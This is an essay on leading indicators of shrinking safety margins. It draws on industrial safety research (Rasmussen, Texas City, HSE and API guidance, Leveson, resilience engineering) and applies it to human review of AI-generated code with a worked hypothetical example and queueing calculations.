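# Leading indicators of eroding safety margins in organisations that rely on AI

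## Safety margins, drift and what a warning sign must do

A safety margin is the distance between how an operation is running and the point at which an ordinary disturbance or error would cause serious harm. Organisations that rely on AI usually have people check its output, and those checks provide much of their margin. The checking can weaken for months without visible effect, because most AI output is sound and carelessly approving sound work does no damage. A leading indicator is a measure that should change early enough for someone to act before harm occurs. Safety researchers wanted such measures for ships, aircraft, power plants and hospitals long before anyone needed them for AI, so this section starts with their account of how margins shrink.

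### An edge that nobody can see

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) described work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the first fails financially, and one that crosses the second gives its staff more work than they can bear. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, and crossing it may cause an irreversible accident. Managers move away from financial failure by asking for more output at lower cost, and workers move away from overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures push work towards the third boundary, even when nobody is reckless. People vary how they work from day to day, and the two pressures turn that variation into a steady drift in that direction.

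A firm can see its costs in its accounts, and tired staff know that they are tired, but it is much harder to tell how close the firm is to an accident. Hazardous operations have several layers of protection, so neglecting one has no visible effect. Rasmussen expected these protections to decay under lasting cost pressure. How far one person can safely cut corners also depends on what colleagues in other departments are doing. A programmer can skim a proposed code change reasonably safely if the automated tests that follow the review are thorough, but may not know that another team cut back those tests last month.

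Suppose a team receives 1,000 AI outputs a week, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewers catch 18, a detection rate of 90%. The two escaped errors (wrong outputs that pass review) do no harm, because later tests and repairs can absorb up to ten a week. Over a year the reviewers grow less careful, and the detection rate falls to 60%. Eight errors now escape each week, still without harm. Then a routine software update doubles the number of wrong outputs to 40, and 16 escape, more than the later tests and repairs can absorb. At the original detection rate, only four would have escaped. The margin had already shrunk from eight errors a week to two before the update, but a count of accidents would still have been zero.

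Rasmussen treated safety as a control problem, in which somebody has to compare the actual state of the work with its limits. He wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." He doubted that widening the margin would help for long, since people adapt by using up the extra room, and he thought that safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. He put more hope in making the limits visible to the people who work near them and giving those people a chance to practise there.

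Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, applied this model to hospitals and added a marginal boundary, a line set by the organisation inside the accident boundary to mark the limit of what it will accept. They define a near miss as an episode that crosses the marginal boundary without reaching the accident boundary. The marginal boundary moves inwards after a painful, public accident, but drifts outwards during a long quiet period as people cross it and find that nothing happens. Cook and Rasmussen wrote of the accident boundary, "Only accidents provide unambiguous information about its position."

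They also distinguished how close an operation runs to the limit of safe operation from how steadily it moves. An operation that moves in small steps may run close to the limit for years without an accident, while one that runs further away can cross it in one large step. A warning sign that detects slow decay could therefore miss a sudden shift, and replacing one AI model with another is an obvious candidate for such a shift.

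*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a computer simulation of the theory, reproduced the migration under pressure for better performance. This supports the theory's logic but does not give managers a measure they could use. Cook and Rasmussen themselves remarked in 2005 that there was little or no work on locating a real operation within the model.

### How drift comes to look normal

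Drift is gradual movement towards the point of serious harm through small changes that each seem reasonable. Sidney Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* calls it the greatest remaining risk in aviation systems that are already safe, and traces it to an imbalance in feedback. The savings from a shortcut show up at once and in units that everybody understands, but nobody can say how much safety was lost. When a flight lands without trouble, the decision behind it looks safe and becomes the starting point for the next small step, although Dekker stressed that past success does not prove an operation is safe. The interval between greasings of one critical tail part grew in this way from about 300 flight hours to about 2,550 before an Alaska Airlines jet crashed in 2000.

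The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the social side of this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from the rules as normal because nothing bad followed. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that, before the loss, NASA had come to accept a known problem with rubber seals because the shuttle kept returning. A note on Vaughan's book from the US health research agency AHRQ makes the point that matters most for warning signs, which is that people with a settled belief tend to read a warning as consistent with it when they should take it as a reason to drop the belief.

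Normalisation also makes incident records less reliable, because staff report what strikes them as abnormal and stop reporting a shortcut once it is routine. The number of reported incidents can then fall while safety margins shrink. Dekker even argued that in very safe systems accidents follow normal work, with no series of incidents beforehand. If that is right, looking for small accidents that foretell a large one will often turn up nothing, and an indicator has to detect changes in ordinary work.

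The usual terms for safety indicators, "leading" and "lagging", come from workplace safety. The US regulator OSHA describes lagging indicators as measures of past events, such as the rate of injuries or deaths, and leading indicators as preventive measures that can reveal problems in a safety programme. It advises employers to use leading indicators to drive change and lagging ones to judge whether the change worked. The same event can be either, depending on the failure being tracked. If a reviewer misses a wrong AI output and a later test catches it, the miss is a lagging indicator of failed review and possibly a leading indicator of an accident.

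### When the safeguard is a person reading AI output

An operation is AI-reliant when it could not keep up its normal output without AI and when a wrong AI output could do real damage if nobody stopped it. The AI company Anthropic is a striking example. According to its *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Citing the company's share prospectus, Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reported that by September Claude's share of code contributions had passed 90% and each engineer was contributing over 45 times the daily volume of 2024. Anthropic did not specify what counts as a contribution, so the exact multiple deserves some caution, but even a much smaller one would matter. Engineers cannot read 45 times faster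 than they did in 2024, so either people check far less of each change or something other than a person does much of the checking.

Anthropic has put an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed code changes. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, the company examined past incidents on claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that caused them. Capable engineers had missed those bugs, so human review was imperfect even before the volume of changes rose.

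Most organisations fall back on human oversight as their safeguard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces how lawmakers and vendors converged on it. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a primary safeguard for high-risk systems. Chatbot providers tell users to check the answers, and AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps, stop to ask for approval along the way. Nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and thorough testing of long chains of actions costs more than most organisations can afford, so users have to notice the problems that developers could not test for.

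People are not very good at checking the output of automated systems. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or fail to question it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Complacency is the inattention that grows when a system is usually right. A reviewer who reads 50 outputs a day from a system that errs one time in ten will see about five mistakes a day, which is good reason to stay alert. If the system errs one time in 500, the same reviewer will see about one mistake every ten working days. Approving every output unread would then be correct 99.8% of the time and would save the reviewer time.

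Mitchell and colleagues add approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated requests for permission stop paying attention to what they permit. They also return to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. They wrote a position paper, and some of its evidence on AI agents comes from early studies and developers' own accounts. The older research on automation gives good reason to take the worry seriously, but it cannot show how fast review is deteriorating in any particular office.

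### Four measures and four tests

Four measures are the main candidates for detecting that decay. The acceptance rate is the share of AI outputs that the reviewer approves unchanged, and the remainder, which the reviewer rejects or changes, is the override rate. Review time is the time a person actively spends examining one output, excluding the time it waits in a queue. An unverified handoff occurs when AI output goes to the next person, system or AI agent without anyone checking it. A workaround is a way of getting work done that bypasses a required safeguard.

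Any of them can be put on a dashboard. To be worth acting on, a measure has to pass four tests.

1. **It tracks the margin.** The measure moves when the margin shrinks and stays put when it does not. A rising acceptance rate is ambiguous on this score, since it fits a better AI as well as a lazier reviewer.
2. **It moves early enough.** The warning has to come sooner than the time it takes to respond. If a team needs three months to train more reviewers, a sign that appears a week before the accident is of little use to it.
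3. **It gives few false alarms.** Dangerous states are rare, which makes this harder than it sounds. Take 200 teams, four of them close to the edge, and an indicator that flags three of those four along with a tenth of the others. It raises about 23 alarms, and only three are real.
4. **It leads to action.** Somebody with the authority to slow the work must see the measure, believe it and do something. Before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, did warn about the cold, and their own managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them.

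The tests conflict. A lower alarm threshold gives earlier warning but makes alarms less credible, because people who have chased twenty false ones will be slow to chase the next. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) describes further difficulties specific to software. Many of the useful signals are shares of a whole, such as how a team divides its effort, so when one share rises another must fall. Standard anomaly-detection methods can mistake a harmless trade-off between shares for a build-up of risk. Software systems also change so often that a monitoring scheme may be out of date before the rare event it was built to catch occurs.

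Opinions differ on where to find a measure that meets this test. One approach is to track the condition of each safeguard and treat any degradation as the warning. A rival approach is to monitor whether the assumptions behind a system still hold and how much spare capacity it has left. Others would measure drift directly from records of human review. Some people deny that reduced human review means a smaller margin, provided that automated checks take over the work. Sceptics of warning signs in general expect organisations to explain them away, or to turn the measures into targets that staff learn to hit.

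Much of the disagreement is factual. It concerns whether leading indicators have predicted accidents in the industries that have used them longest, whether acceptance rates and review times can distinguish careful review from careless review, and whether unverified handoffs and workarounds come before harm or are simply common everywhere. People also disagree about whether planted errors, mistakes that someone deliberately puts into the work to see whether reviewers catch them, measure the margin better than logs do. Most of the AI evidence on these points comes from software development in 2025 and 2026, because review is best recorded there. The tools log who approved each pull request (a proposed change to shared code) and when.

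## The case for tracking the condition of each safeguard

Process safety is the branch of engineering concerned with preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle dangerous materials. People in the field hold that major accidents happen when several safeguards fail together, so they want to know the condition of each one separately, even while the others still work. An explosion at a refinery whose injury rate had been very low did much to spread this view.

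### A refinery with a good injury record

On 23 March 2005 a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled while workers were restarting a processing unit. Pressure-relief devices opened and sent hot, flammable liquid into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The drum could not hold it all, and some escaped and ignited. The explosions and fire killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

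*Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) points out that the site's injury rate before the explosion was a third of the industry average. The rate improved so much in 2004 that BP paid the whole workforce a bonus. Three people died at the site that year, but the official injury rate excludes deaths.

At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was managing the risk of explosions acceptably. Most injuries at a refinery come from falls, vehicles and similar hazards, which have little to do with what is inside the pipes. Explosions are so rare that in a normal year they add nothing to the injury rate. A refinery can therefore halve its injuries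 with better handrails and driver training while its pipes keep corroding.

BP had more relevant data. Texas City reported 399 losses of containment (escapes of material from pipes, tanks or other equipment) in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. A mid-2003 report to a committee of BP's board included a promise to monitor these leaks and overdue inspections. Yet the refining division's safety and environmental report for 2005 tracked eight measures, four on injuries or driving and four on the environment. Staff also combined the refineries' figures as they passed them up the company, so a senior manager could not see from the formal reports that one refinery was getting worse. For most of the workforce, half of the bonus rewarded cost control and a tenth rewarded safety, which BP measured by injuries.

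The leak count rose for two years before the explosion, which seems like ample time to respond, but it failed the last of the four tests for a warning sign because nobody with the power to slow the work acted on it. The warning may look clearer in hindsight than it did then, and a rise in reported leaks can partly reflect better reporting. BP had also promised to watch overdue inspections, which by its own figures fell at Texas City from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,788 in 2004. The backlog was still large, but a board that followed only the trend would have seen improvement.

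### Two measures for every safeguard

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had already been working on this problem with the chemical industry. Three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000 had exposed the same reliance on injury figures. In 2006, HSE published the resulting guide, *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254).

The guide is based on the premise that every safeguard deteriorates if nobody checks it. It uses the psychologist James Reason's model, in which each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. HSE adds that a serious failure in one critical safeguard can sometimes be enough to cause an accident. Apart from some advice on appointing people and collecting data, the method is as follows.

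1. Choose a scenario and its immediate cause. HSE's worked example is a site with two tank farms that receives chemicals by ship, where a worn hose might burst during unloading and spill flammable liquid.
2. List the safeguards against that cause. For wear, these are inspection and maintenance, competent staff, sound plant design and control over modifications to the plant.
3. Describe what success looks like for each safeguard and choose a lagging measure of whether it was achieved. Success for inspection and maintenance means no unexpected leaks from failed equipment, so the lagging measure is the number of such leaks.
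4. Find the parts of the safeguard that must work every time, or that deteriorate fastest, and choose leading measures for them. HSE picked the percentage of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when someone inspects it, and the percentage of repairs finished on time.
5. Set a tolerance for each leading measure, the point at which a deviation goes to senior managers. The management team sets it, and the person responsible for the activity does not. Someone then has to follow up every deviation.

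HSE calls the pairing "dual assurance". The leading measure shows whether people are maintaining the control, and the lagging measure shows whether it failed when the plant needed it. In the guide's tank-farm example, each safeguard gets one lagging measure and at most two leading ones, because busy managers lose interest in long lists. HSE considered using the percentage of inspections carried out on schedule, as many companies do, but dropped it. A plant can inspect every hose on time and find that half of them are worn out, so the inspection results are a better indicator of the safeguard's condition.

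The guide also explains what to conclude when the two kinds of measure disagree. If the leading measures look good but the lagging one is poor, the control probably does not work, even if people maintain it diligently. If the leading measures are poor but the lagging one looks fine, HSE suggests that the company is probably measuring something too far removed from the critical control.

The second piece of advice is risky because poor maintenance with no failures yet is also what drift looks like in its early stages. A manager who follows the guide may replace the one measure that was giving a warning. It would be safer to check the safeguard directly first, and to discard the measure only if the safeguard is sound.

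### Four tiers, two of them public

In the United States, the CSB asked for a national standard on process-safety indicators. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil and gas industry's trade association, published one in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754 (RP 754), which sorts indicators into four tiers. API (2026) announced the fourth edition on 6 August 2026.

Tier 1 covers releases with the worst consequences, such as a death, an injury that keeps a worker off the job or an official evacuation of the neighbourhood. Tier 2 covers releases with less serious consequences. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from an industry-backed engineering centre that follows the standard's second edition, put a fire costing the company $100,000 or more in Tier 1 and one costing between $2,500 and $100,000 in Tier 2. The fourth edition adjusts these thresholds for inflation. Tier 3 covers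 near misses and other events that challenged the safeguards, and Tier 4 covers how well people operate the plant and run its safety systems. In Keim's testimony to the CSB for the institute, examples of Tier 4 measures included training completed on schedule, emergency drills, and the completion and results of checks on safety-critical equipment.

The definitions exclude ordinary workplace accidents. If a worker falls from a ladder beside a reactor and misses a day's work, the fall counts only if a chemical release caused it. BP's managers could not have reassured themselves with the injury rate if their main safety figures had followed this rule.

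API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for public reporting but intends Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use because their indicators are specific to each facility. This is sensible, since a count of overdue valve tests means something different at a plant with 50 valves than at one with 5,000. But it means outsiders can compare companies only on releases that have already happened, while the early warnings are seen only within the company, whose managers may be ignoring them. The CSB accepted the standard in 2022 as an alternative to what it had asked for, but noted that the drafting committee had included no regulators, environmental groups or community leaders.

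### Do the labels matter?

Hopkins responded to the Baker report and the HSE guide in a 2009 paper in *Safety Science*. He thought both documents were valuable but confused about what "leading" and "lagging" mean. He began by separating two distinctions that people often treat as one, and set them out as a grid. The examples in this version of the grid come from his paper and the Baker report.

| | Leading | Lagging |
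|---|---|---|
| Personal safety | Safety audits carried out on time | Injury rate |
| Process safety | Share of equipment overdue for inspection | Leaks and other losses of containment |

BP relied on the top right-hand cell. The Baker report at one point blamed the company for using lagging indicators, but Hopkins replied that BP's mistake was choosing an indicator from the wrong row. A lagging measure of leaks would have served it well. The panel's most prominent proposal for a new indicator was a combined count of fires, explosions, hazardous releases and process-related injuries, which is also a lagging indicator.

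Hopkins then showed that HSE's guide applies its labels inconsistently. An alarm that fails a routine test counts as a leading indicator under the guide's formal definition, because a planned check revealed the fault. But the guide also describes leading indicators as measures of inputs and lagging indicators as measures of outcomes, which would make the failure a lagging indicator, since a broken alarm is a bad outcome however it is discovered. Hopkins preferred to distinguish three kinds of measure: the amount of safety activity, the number of failures that activity finds, and the number of failures in actual use. Companies he had studied used all three without caring which were leading.

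Hopkins judged a measure by whether it shows how well the controls work and whether the events it counts are common enough to form a rate. An industry can judge its safety by its death rate, but a single site may go years without a death, so it has to count something more frequent, such as leaks. Where controls fail in use often enough to form a rate, Hopkins thought those failures were the best indicator, since each one has already brought the plant closer to an accident. In his view, a company should move back towards tests and inspections "only so far as is necessary to identify countable occurrences."

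He trusted measures of activity least. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of people trained can shorten the course to train more people, with a clear conscience and no false figures, whereas understating the number of broken valves requires some dishonesty.

Hopkins is right that a company can waste a lot of time arguing over labels. Pairing leading and lagging indicators is still useful, because comparing how well people maintain a control with how often it fails can help a manager find out what is wrong. That comparison assumes the two measures are connected. Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) reviewed the literature in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* and concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated that connection. They found little published empirical research on process-safety indicators of any kind, and noted that some researchers had given up the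 leading and lagging labels.

The strongest case for tracking each safeguard is that it is a way to find known weaknesses while there is time to repair them. The method's supporters do not promise forecasts. Baker and colleagues warned that equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date, and IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, cautions that leading measures do not predict the future. Whether they have any predictive value must be tested statistically, since the logic of the method cannot settle it. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who sat on the Baker Panel, goes further, criticising generic indicators that do not come from the assumptions behind a particular system.

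### Human review as a safeguard

HSE says that any enterprise that needs a high level of assurance that its systems still work can use its method, and an organisation that uses AI to write software could apply it. For example, engineers at a hypothetical payments company approve 400 AI-written changes to its payment code each month. The scenario to prevent is a faulty change that charges thousands of customers twice. The company's safeguards are human review, automated tests, releasing changes to a few customers at a time, and a way to undo a bad release.

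Human review succeeds when reviewers approve no change that contains a serious error. The lagging measure is the number of serious escaped errors that a later test, the gradual release or a customer exposes each month. The leading measure could be the percentage of changes that receive a full review, which the company might define as one where an engineer trained on the payment code reads the entire change and records which risks they checked. The head of engineering sets the tolerance at 90%, so that the reviewers do not set their own. In RP 754's terms, the leading measure would belong in Tier 4, and the lagging measure would belong in Tier 3 provided that a later safeguard stops the error before it does harm.

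Suppose that eight of the 400 changes contain a serious error, that a full review catches 90% of such errors and that a quick skim catches 30%. In January 95% of changes get a full review, and about one error a month escapes. By June the pressure of work has cut full reviews to 75%, and the average number of escapes has doubled to two. The drop in the leading measure is easy to see, because full reviews have fallen from 380 to 300, well below the tolerance. The lagging measure, the number of escapes, is much harder to read. Even at January's standard of review, chance alone would produce two or more escapes in over a quarter of months, and at June's standard more than a third of months would still show one or none. This is Hopkins's point about rates. A company with hundreds of escapes a month could rely on counting them, but this one has to measure the reviewing itself.

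Suppose instead that full reviews stay at 95% while escapes climb to five a month. On HSE's reading, people are performing the control as designed and it no longer works. Perhaps a new AI model makes mistakes that reviewers have never learned to recognise, or perhaps reviewers are filling in the record without reading the code, which is the weakness Hopkins saw in every measure of activity. To tell these apart, the company could have a second engineer carefully reread a random sample of approved changes, without seeing the first reviewer's notes, and record how often the approval was sound. This is the nearest equivalent to HSE's preferred measure for hoses and valves, the percentage that perform to specification on inspection. The company could also plant known errors in changes sent for review.

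Escaped errors are also harder to count than leaks in a refinery. Workers can often see or smell a leak, but an escaped error is counted only if something later exposes it. If the company's automated tests deteriorate along with its human review, fewer escaped errors will be found, and this lagging measure will seem to improve while both safeguards are failing. The company therefore cannot judge its reviewers by escaped errors unless it also checks the tests that find them.

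## The case for watching a system's own assumptions and spare capacity

A safeguard can work as designed and still fail to protect people because conditions no longer match what its designers expected. An airliner's collision-avoidance unit may pass every self-test while the airspace around it becomes more crowded than its engineers allowed for, and tracking the unit's condition would give no warning of this. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who sat on the Baker panel, therefore wants organisations to monitor the assumptions on which their safety depends. Researchers in resilience engineering, which studies how organisations cope with surprises, would monitor how much capacity an organisation has left to deal with the next one. Leveson and these researchers both think that a standard industry-wide list of warning signs is the wrong place to start.

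In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) observed that decades of work on general indicators, such as maintenance backlogs and small leaks, had produced little progress, and suggested that effective ones may not exist. BP partly funded the research. She relied on a review by her student Khawaji (2012), *Developing System-Based Leading Indicators for Proactive Risk Management*. Khawaji reviewed the chemical industry's main guidance, including HSE's and API's, and objected that it treats each indicator as independent when safeguards depend on one another. For example, skimming a code change is reasonably safe only while the tests that follow it are thorough.

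The criticism is less fair to HSE's guide than to shared lists, since HSE's method begins with a specific accident at a specific site. Leveson accepts that most of the guidance starts from an analysis of hazards, but thinks those analyses look only for simple chains of failures. Her paper *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry* (2013) also argues that telling staff to be mindful of weak signals asks the impossible. They need to know what to look for, because there are always many odd signs before an accident and most of them mean nothing.

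### Every design rests on assumptions

Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has broken or become dangerously weak. She adapted the idea from assumption-based planning, a method that the research organisation RAND developed mainly for the US Army. Her main example is TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on most commercial aircraft, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its engineers assumed that traffic would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, for 20 years. Many of TCAS's calculations depend on that figure, so someone has to keep comparing it with actual traffic and redo the calculations if traffic exceeds it.

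Other assumptions concern people. Before two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the designers of the wider system had assumed that two air traffic controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey TCAS over a conflicting instruction from a controller, and that airlines would train them to do so. For some time, the Swiss control centre handling the flights had not kept two controllers on duty at night. The airline's training had also long been inadequate, and apparently nobody was checking it. Either shortfall could have served as a warning, but equipment tests would not have revealed it.

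Leveson's starkest case is the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a release of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, killed thousands of people in 1984. The operating manual required staff to keep the storage tanks no more than half full and to cool the chemical with a refrigeration unit. But the plant was losing money, and Union Carbide ordered cost cuts without considering how they might affect safety. Staff stopped following both rules. When they turned off the refrigeration unit, probably to save money, they also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so they no longer had an early warning of overheating. Managers cut maintenance severely and left critical jobs unfilled when workers called in sick.

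Anyone checking the assumption that refrigeration kept the tanks at Bhopal cool would have found it false as soon as the unit was shut off. But the company already had warnings. Two years before the disaster, an audit had found many of the safety devices inoperable or inadequate, including alarms and the gas scrubber. A similar accident at the plant had killed one person the year before the audit. Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone fixed the problems. Bhopal is therefore better evidence for deciding in advance how to respond to a warning than for new ways of finding one.

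Leveson's procedure covers both. In outline, it has three steps.

1. Derive the assumptions from the hazard analysis. Analysts map who controls what, then ask how each control action could become unsafe. Someone might omit it, take it when it is dangerous, take it at the wrong time, or stop too soon or carry on too long. The analysts work out how each of these could happen, and whatever the designers rely on to prevent it is an assumption.
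2. Attach a check to each assumption, recording how and when somebody will carry it out. Some assumptions need regular measurement and others an occasional audit. Some become doubtful only after a foreseeable change, such as the arrival of a new type of aircraft. Leveson calls such a point a signpost and plans a fresh analysis for when it comes.
3. Decide the response in advance. People under pressure find reasons to dismiss bad news, so the organisation should settle what it will do before there is any bad news to dismiss. If project managers face conflicting pressures, someone independent of them may need to do the checking.

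One of Leveson's examples resembles the problem of reviewing AI output. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA made an independent technical authority responsible for approving exceptions to safety requirements. She saw a risk that approvals would take so long that engineers would stop asking for them. The indicator is a rise in approval time, and the planned response is to find out why approvals are slowing and speed them up. In principle, this gives NASA time to act before engineers start bypassing the safeguard.

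Leveson chooses which assumptions to monitor by asking only whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. Many risk managers would instead estimate how likely each one is to fail, but nobody has a sound way to calculate the probability that operators will change their habits or that software will issue an unsafe command. Estimates for new technology can also be badly wrong. The assumed rate of battery failures on the Boeing 787 was one in 10 million flight hours, but two happened in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. And when engineers label a hazard improbable at the start of a project, they tend not to study how it might arise, so they never learn whether the label was right.

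This is a good argument against dismissing hazards early. It helps less with the long list that results, because almost anything is possible. Leveson ranks the entries by severity and lets people ignore events as far-fetched as a meteorite hitting an aircraft, which reintroduces likelihood indirectly. She concedes that plausibility may be a proxy for likelihood, but thinks that choosing between "possible" and "impossible" leaves less room for error than assigning a precise number.

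### Five assumptions behind one review process

At the hypothetical payments company, the hazard is still a faulty change that charges customers twice, and the control action is the reviewer's decision to approve or reject the change. A change might reach customers without any decision, or before the decision is made. A reviewer might approve a faulty change, or stop reading before reaching the fault. The company might list five assumptions it relies on to prevent these failures.

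| Assumption | Check | Response decided in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have 45 minutes for each change | Each week, compare the hours that full reviews need with the hours available | Above 85%, hold back low-priority changes |
| Reviewers understand the payment code without help from the AI | Each quarter, every reviewer traces a payment through the code unaided | Anyone who cannot do it reviews alongside a colleague until they can |
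| Reviewers can recognise the AI's mistakes | A second engineer rereads the first 50 approved changes from every new model | If reviewers missed serious errors, return to the old model |
| Automated tests catch most of what reviewers miss | Each month, look for deleted or weakened tests | Two people review every change until someone restores the tests |
| No change reaches customers without review | Each day, match releases against approvals | Undo the release and find out how it bypassed review |

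The company's earlier leading measure, the share of changes that receive a full review, could stay at 95% while the third and fourth assumptions failed.

The arrival of a new model is a signpost in Leveson's sense, because the company loses its grounds for believing that reviewers will recognise the mistakes. Similar accuracy scores don't show that the new model will need the same amount of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. A company that switched from the second system to the first could have to review about a third more work.

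The company also shouldn't check these assumptions by asking reviewers how confident they feel. In a controlled study that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites, 36 people oversaw a coding agent using generic checks that could not expose silent defects, so they missed the defects and remained confident.

### Room for the next surprise

Resilience engineering starts from the fact that no list of assumptions will ever be complete. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) argues that every system has limits, that their location is uncertain, and that events will eventually exceed them. When that happens, a brittle system's performance collapses. Woods calls the opposite of brittleness "graceful extensibility", the ability to stretch by finding new resources and changing priorities, as an emergency department does after a mass-casualty accident.

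He would measure the risk of saturation by comparing a system's remaining capacity with what current and coming events will demand. A system can use up nearly all its capacity without visibly failing, because capable staff anticipate bottlenecks and work around them. A manager who sees only smooth output may conclude that there is slack to cut, and remove the resources that kept the output smooth.

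Cook and Rasmussen described saturation in a hospital as "going solid", a slang term from nuclear power. A steam boiler is manageable while it contains both steam and water. Once water fills it completely, its behaviour changes suddenly and it becomes hard to control.

In their example, a surgical team was finishing a routine operation but could not move the patient to the recovery room because it was full. One patient there was waiting for an intensive care bed, which was occupied by someone well enough for an ordinary ward. The ward bed was occupied by a patient who was ready to go home and waiting for a relative to collect him. Normally each unit can absorb a delay elsewhere by keeping a patient a little longer, but every unit was full, and the hospital stayed that way for about five weeks.

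Cook and Rasmussen thought that going solid makes accidents more likely, harder to foresee and harder to recover from, though they did not claim that it directly causes them. In another case, staff had begun anaesthetising patients before an intensive care bed was free, because they had come to count on one becoming available. One day none did, and they cancelled the operation with the patient already under anaesthetic. Hospitals are also financially tempted to stay solid, because a full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients.

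Staff under this pressure hide what little spare capacity they have. A doctor might keep a recovered patient in intensive care to save the bed for a later operation, or a unit might claim that an empty bed is being cleaned. This helps the unit but prolongs the shortage and makes official capacity figures unreliable. Overloaded reviewers of AI output could do the same by leaving a finished review open so that nobody assigns them another.

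Spare beds and hours are only part of an organisation's capacity to cope. *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (Hollnagel, 2010) proposes a broader assessment, the Resilience Analysis Grid, which covers four abilities: responding to events, monitoring for near-term threats, anticipating developments further ahead, and learning from experience. Assessors rate each ability on a six-step scale from "excellent" to "missing", using more detailed questions such as how long the organisation could sustain a response, how it knows its indicators are valid, how far ahead it plans, and whether it learns from successes as well as failures. The answers form a profile, and the right balance between the abilities depends on the organisation. A fire brigade, for instance, needs to respond well more than it needs to look far ahead.

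Hollnagel expects users to adapt the questions to their own organisation and to rate how it normally works, ignoring how many accidents it has had lately. A company that relies on AI could ask how long its reviewers would cope if output doubled, or whether it could serve its customers for a day with the AI switched off. The ratings are subjective, and managers may rate themselves too generously. Having reviewers and managers fill in the grid separately could reveal disagreement about how close the operation is to its limits, which Cook and Rasmussen regard as a serious obstacle to safety.

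### When reviewers run out of time

For human review, part of the spare capacity is easy to calculate. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposed that people can review AI output properly only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. The constraint matters widely, since a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, also cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

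At the payments company, V is 400 changes a month and L is 45 minutes, so full review takes 300 hours. If five engineers can each spend 75 hours a month on it, C is 375 hours and the team is working at 80% of capacity. The team reaches its limit at 500 changes. At 600, it would need 450 hours, so either 100 changes go unreviewed or the average review shrinks to 37.5 minutes. Naito expects reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors in both cases, and points to patent examiners, who grant weaker patents when they have less time for each application.

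Hiring helps only for a while if the load keeps growing. At 30% growth a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years, the time the load takes to double. Slowing the growth is more effective. Naito had in mind patent offices, courts and scientific journals, which cannot control how much outsiders send them. A company can limit how much its own AI agents produce, although it may be reluctant to give up the output.

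Delays build up well before the load reaches 100%, because work arrives unevenly. The simplest queueing model treats the whole team as one reviewer. Changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the reviewer finishes them at an average rate μ, with random variation in how long each takes. The load is ρ = λ/μ, which here is the same as VL/C. Let pₙ be the share of time during which n changes are waiting or under review. Over a long period the number must rise from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back, so λpₙ = μpₙ₊₁. Each share is therefore ρ times the one before it, which gives pₙ = (1 − ρ)ρⁿ. The average number of changes in the system is then

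ρ/(1 − ρ)

On average, the system holds 4 changes at 80% load, 9 at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. The payments company would go from 80% to 95% if its monthly changes rose from 400 to 475. That 19% increase in work would put nearly five times as many changes in the system and raise the average time from submission to decision from about a fifth of a working day to four-fifths. The exact figures would differ with five separate reviewers, but they would still rise steeply near full capacity.

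Queue time can therefore give a warning while every change still gets a full review, but only if reviewers keep to their 45 minutes. If they hurry when the queue grows, the queue stays short and the reviews get shallower. If volume rises and the queue stays the same length, a manager should check whether review time has fallen before treating the steady queue as a good sign.

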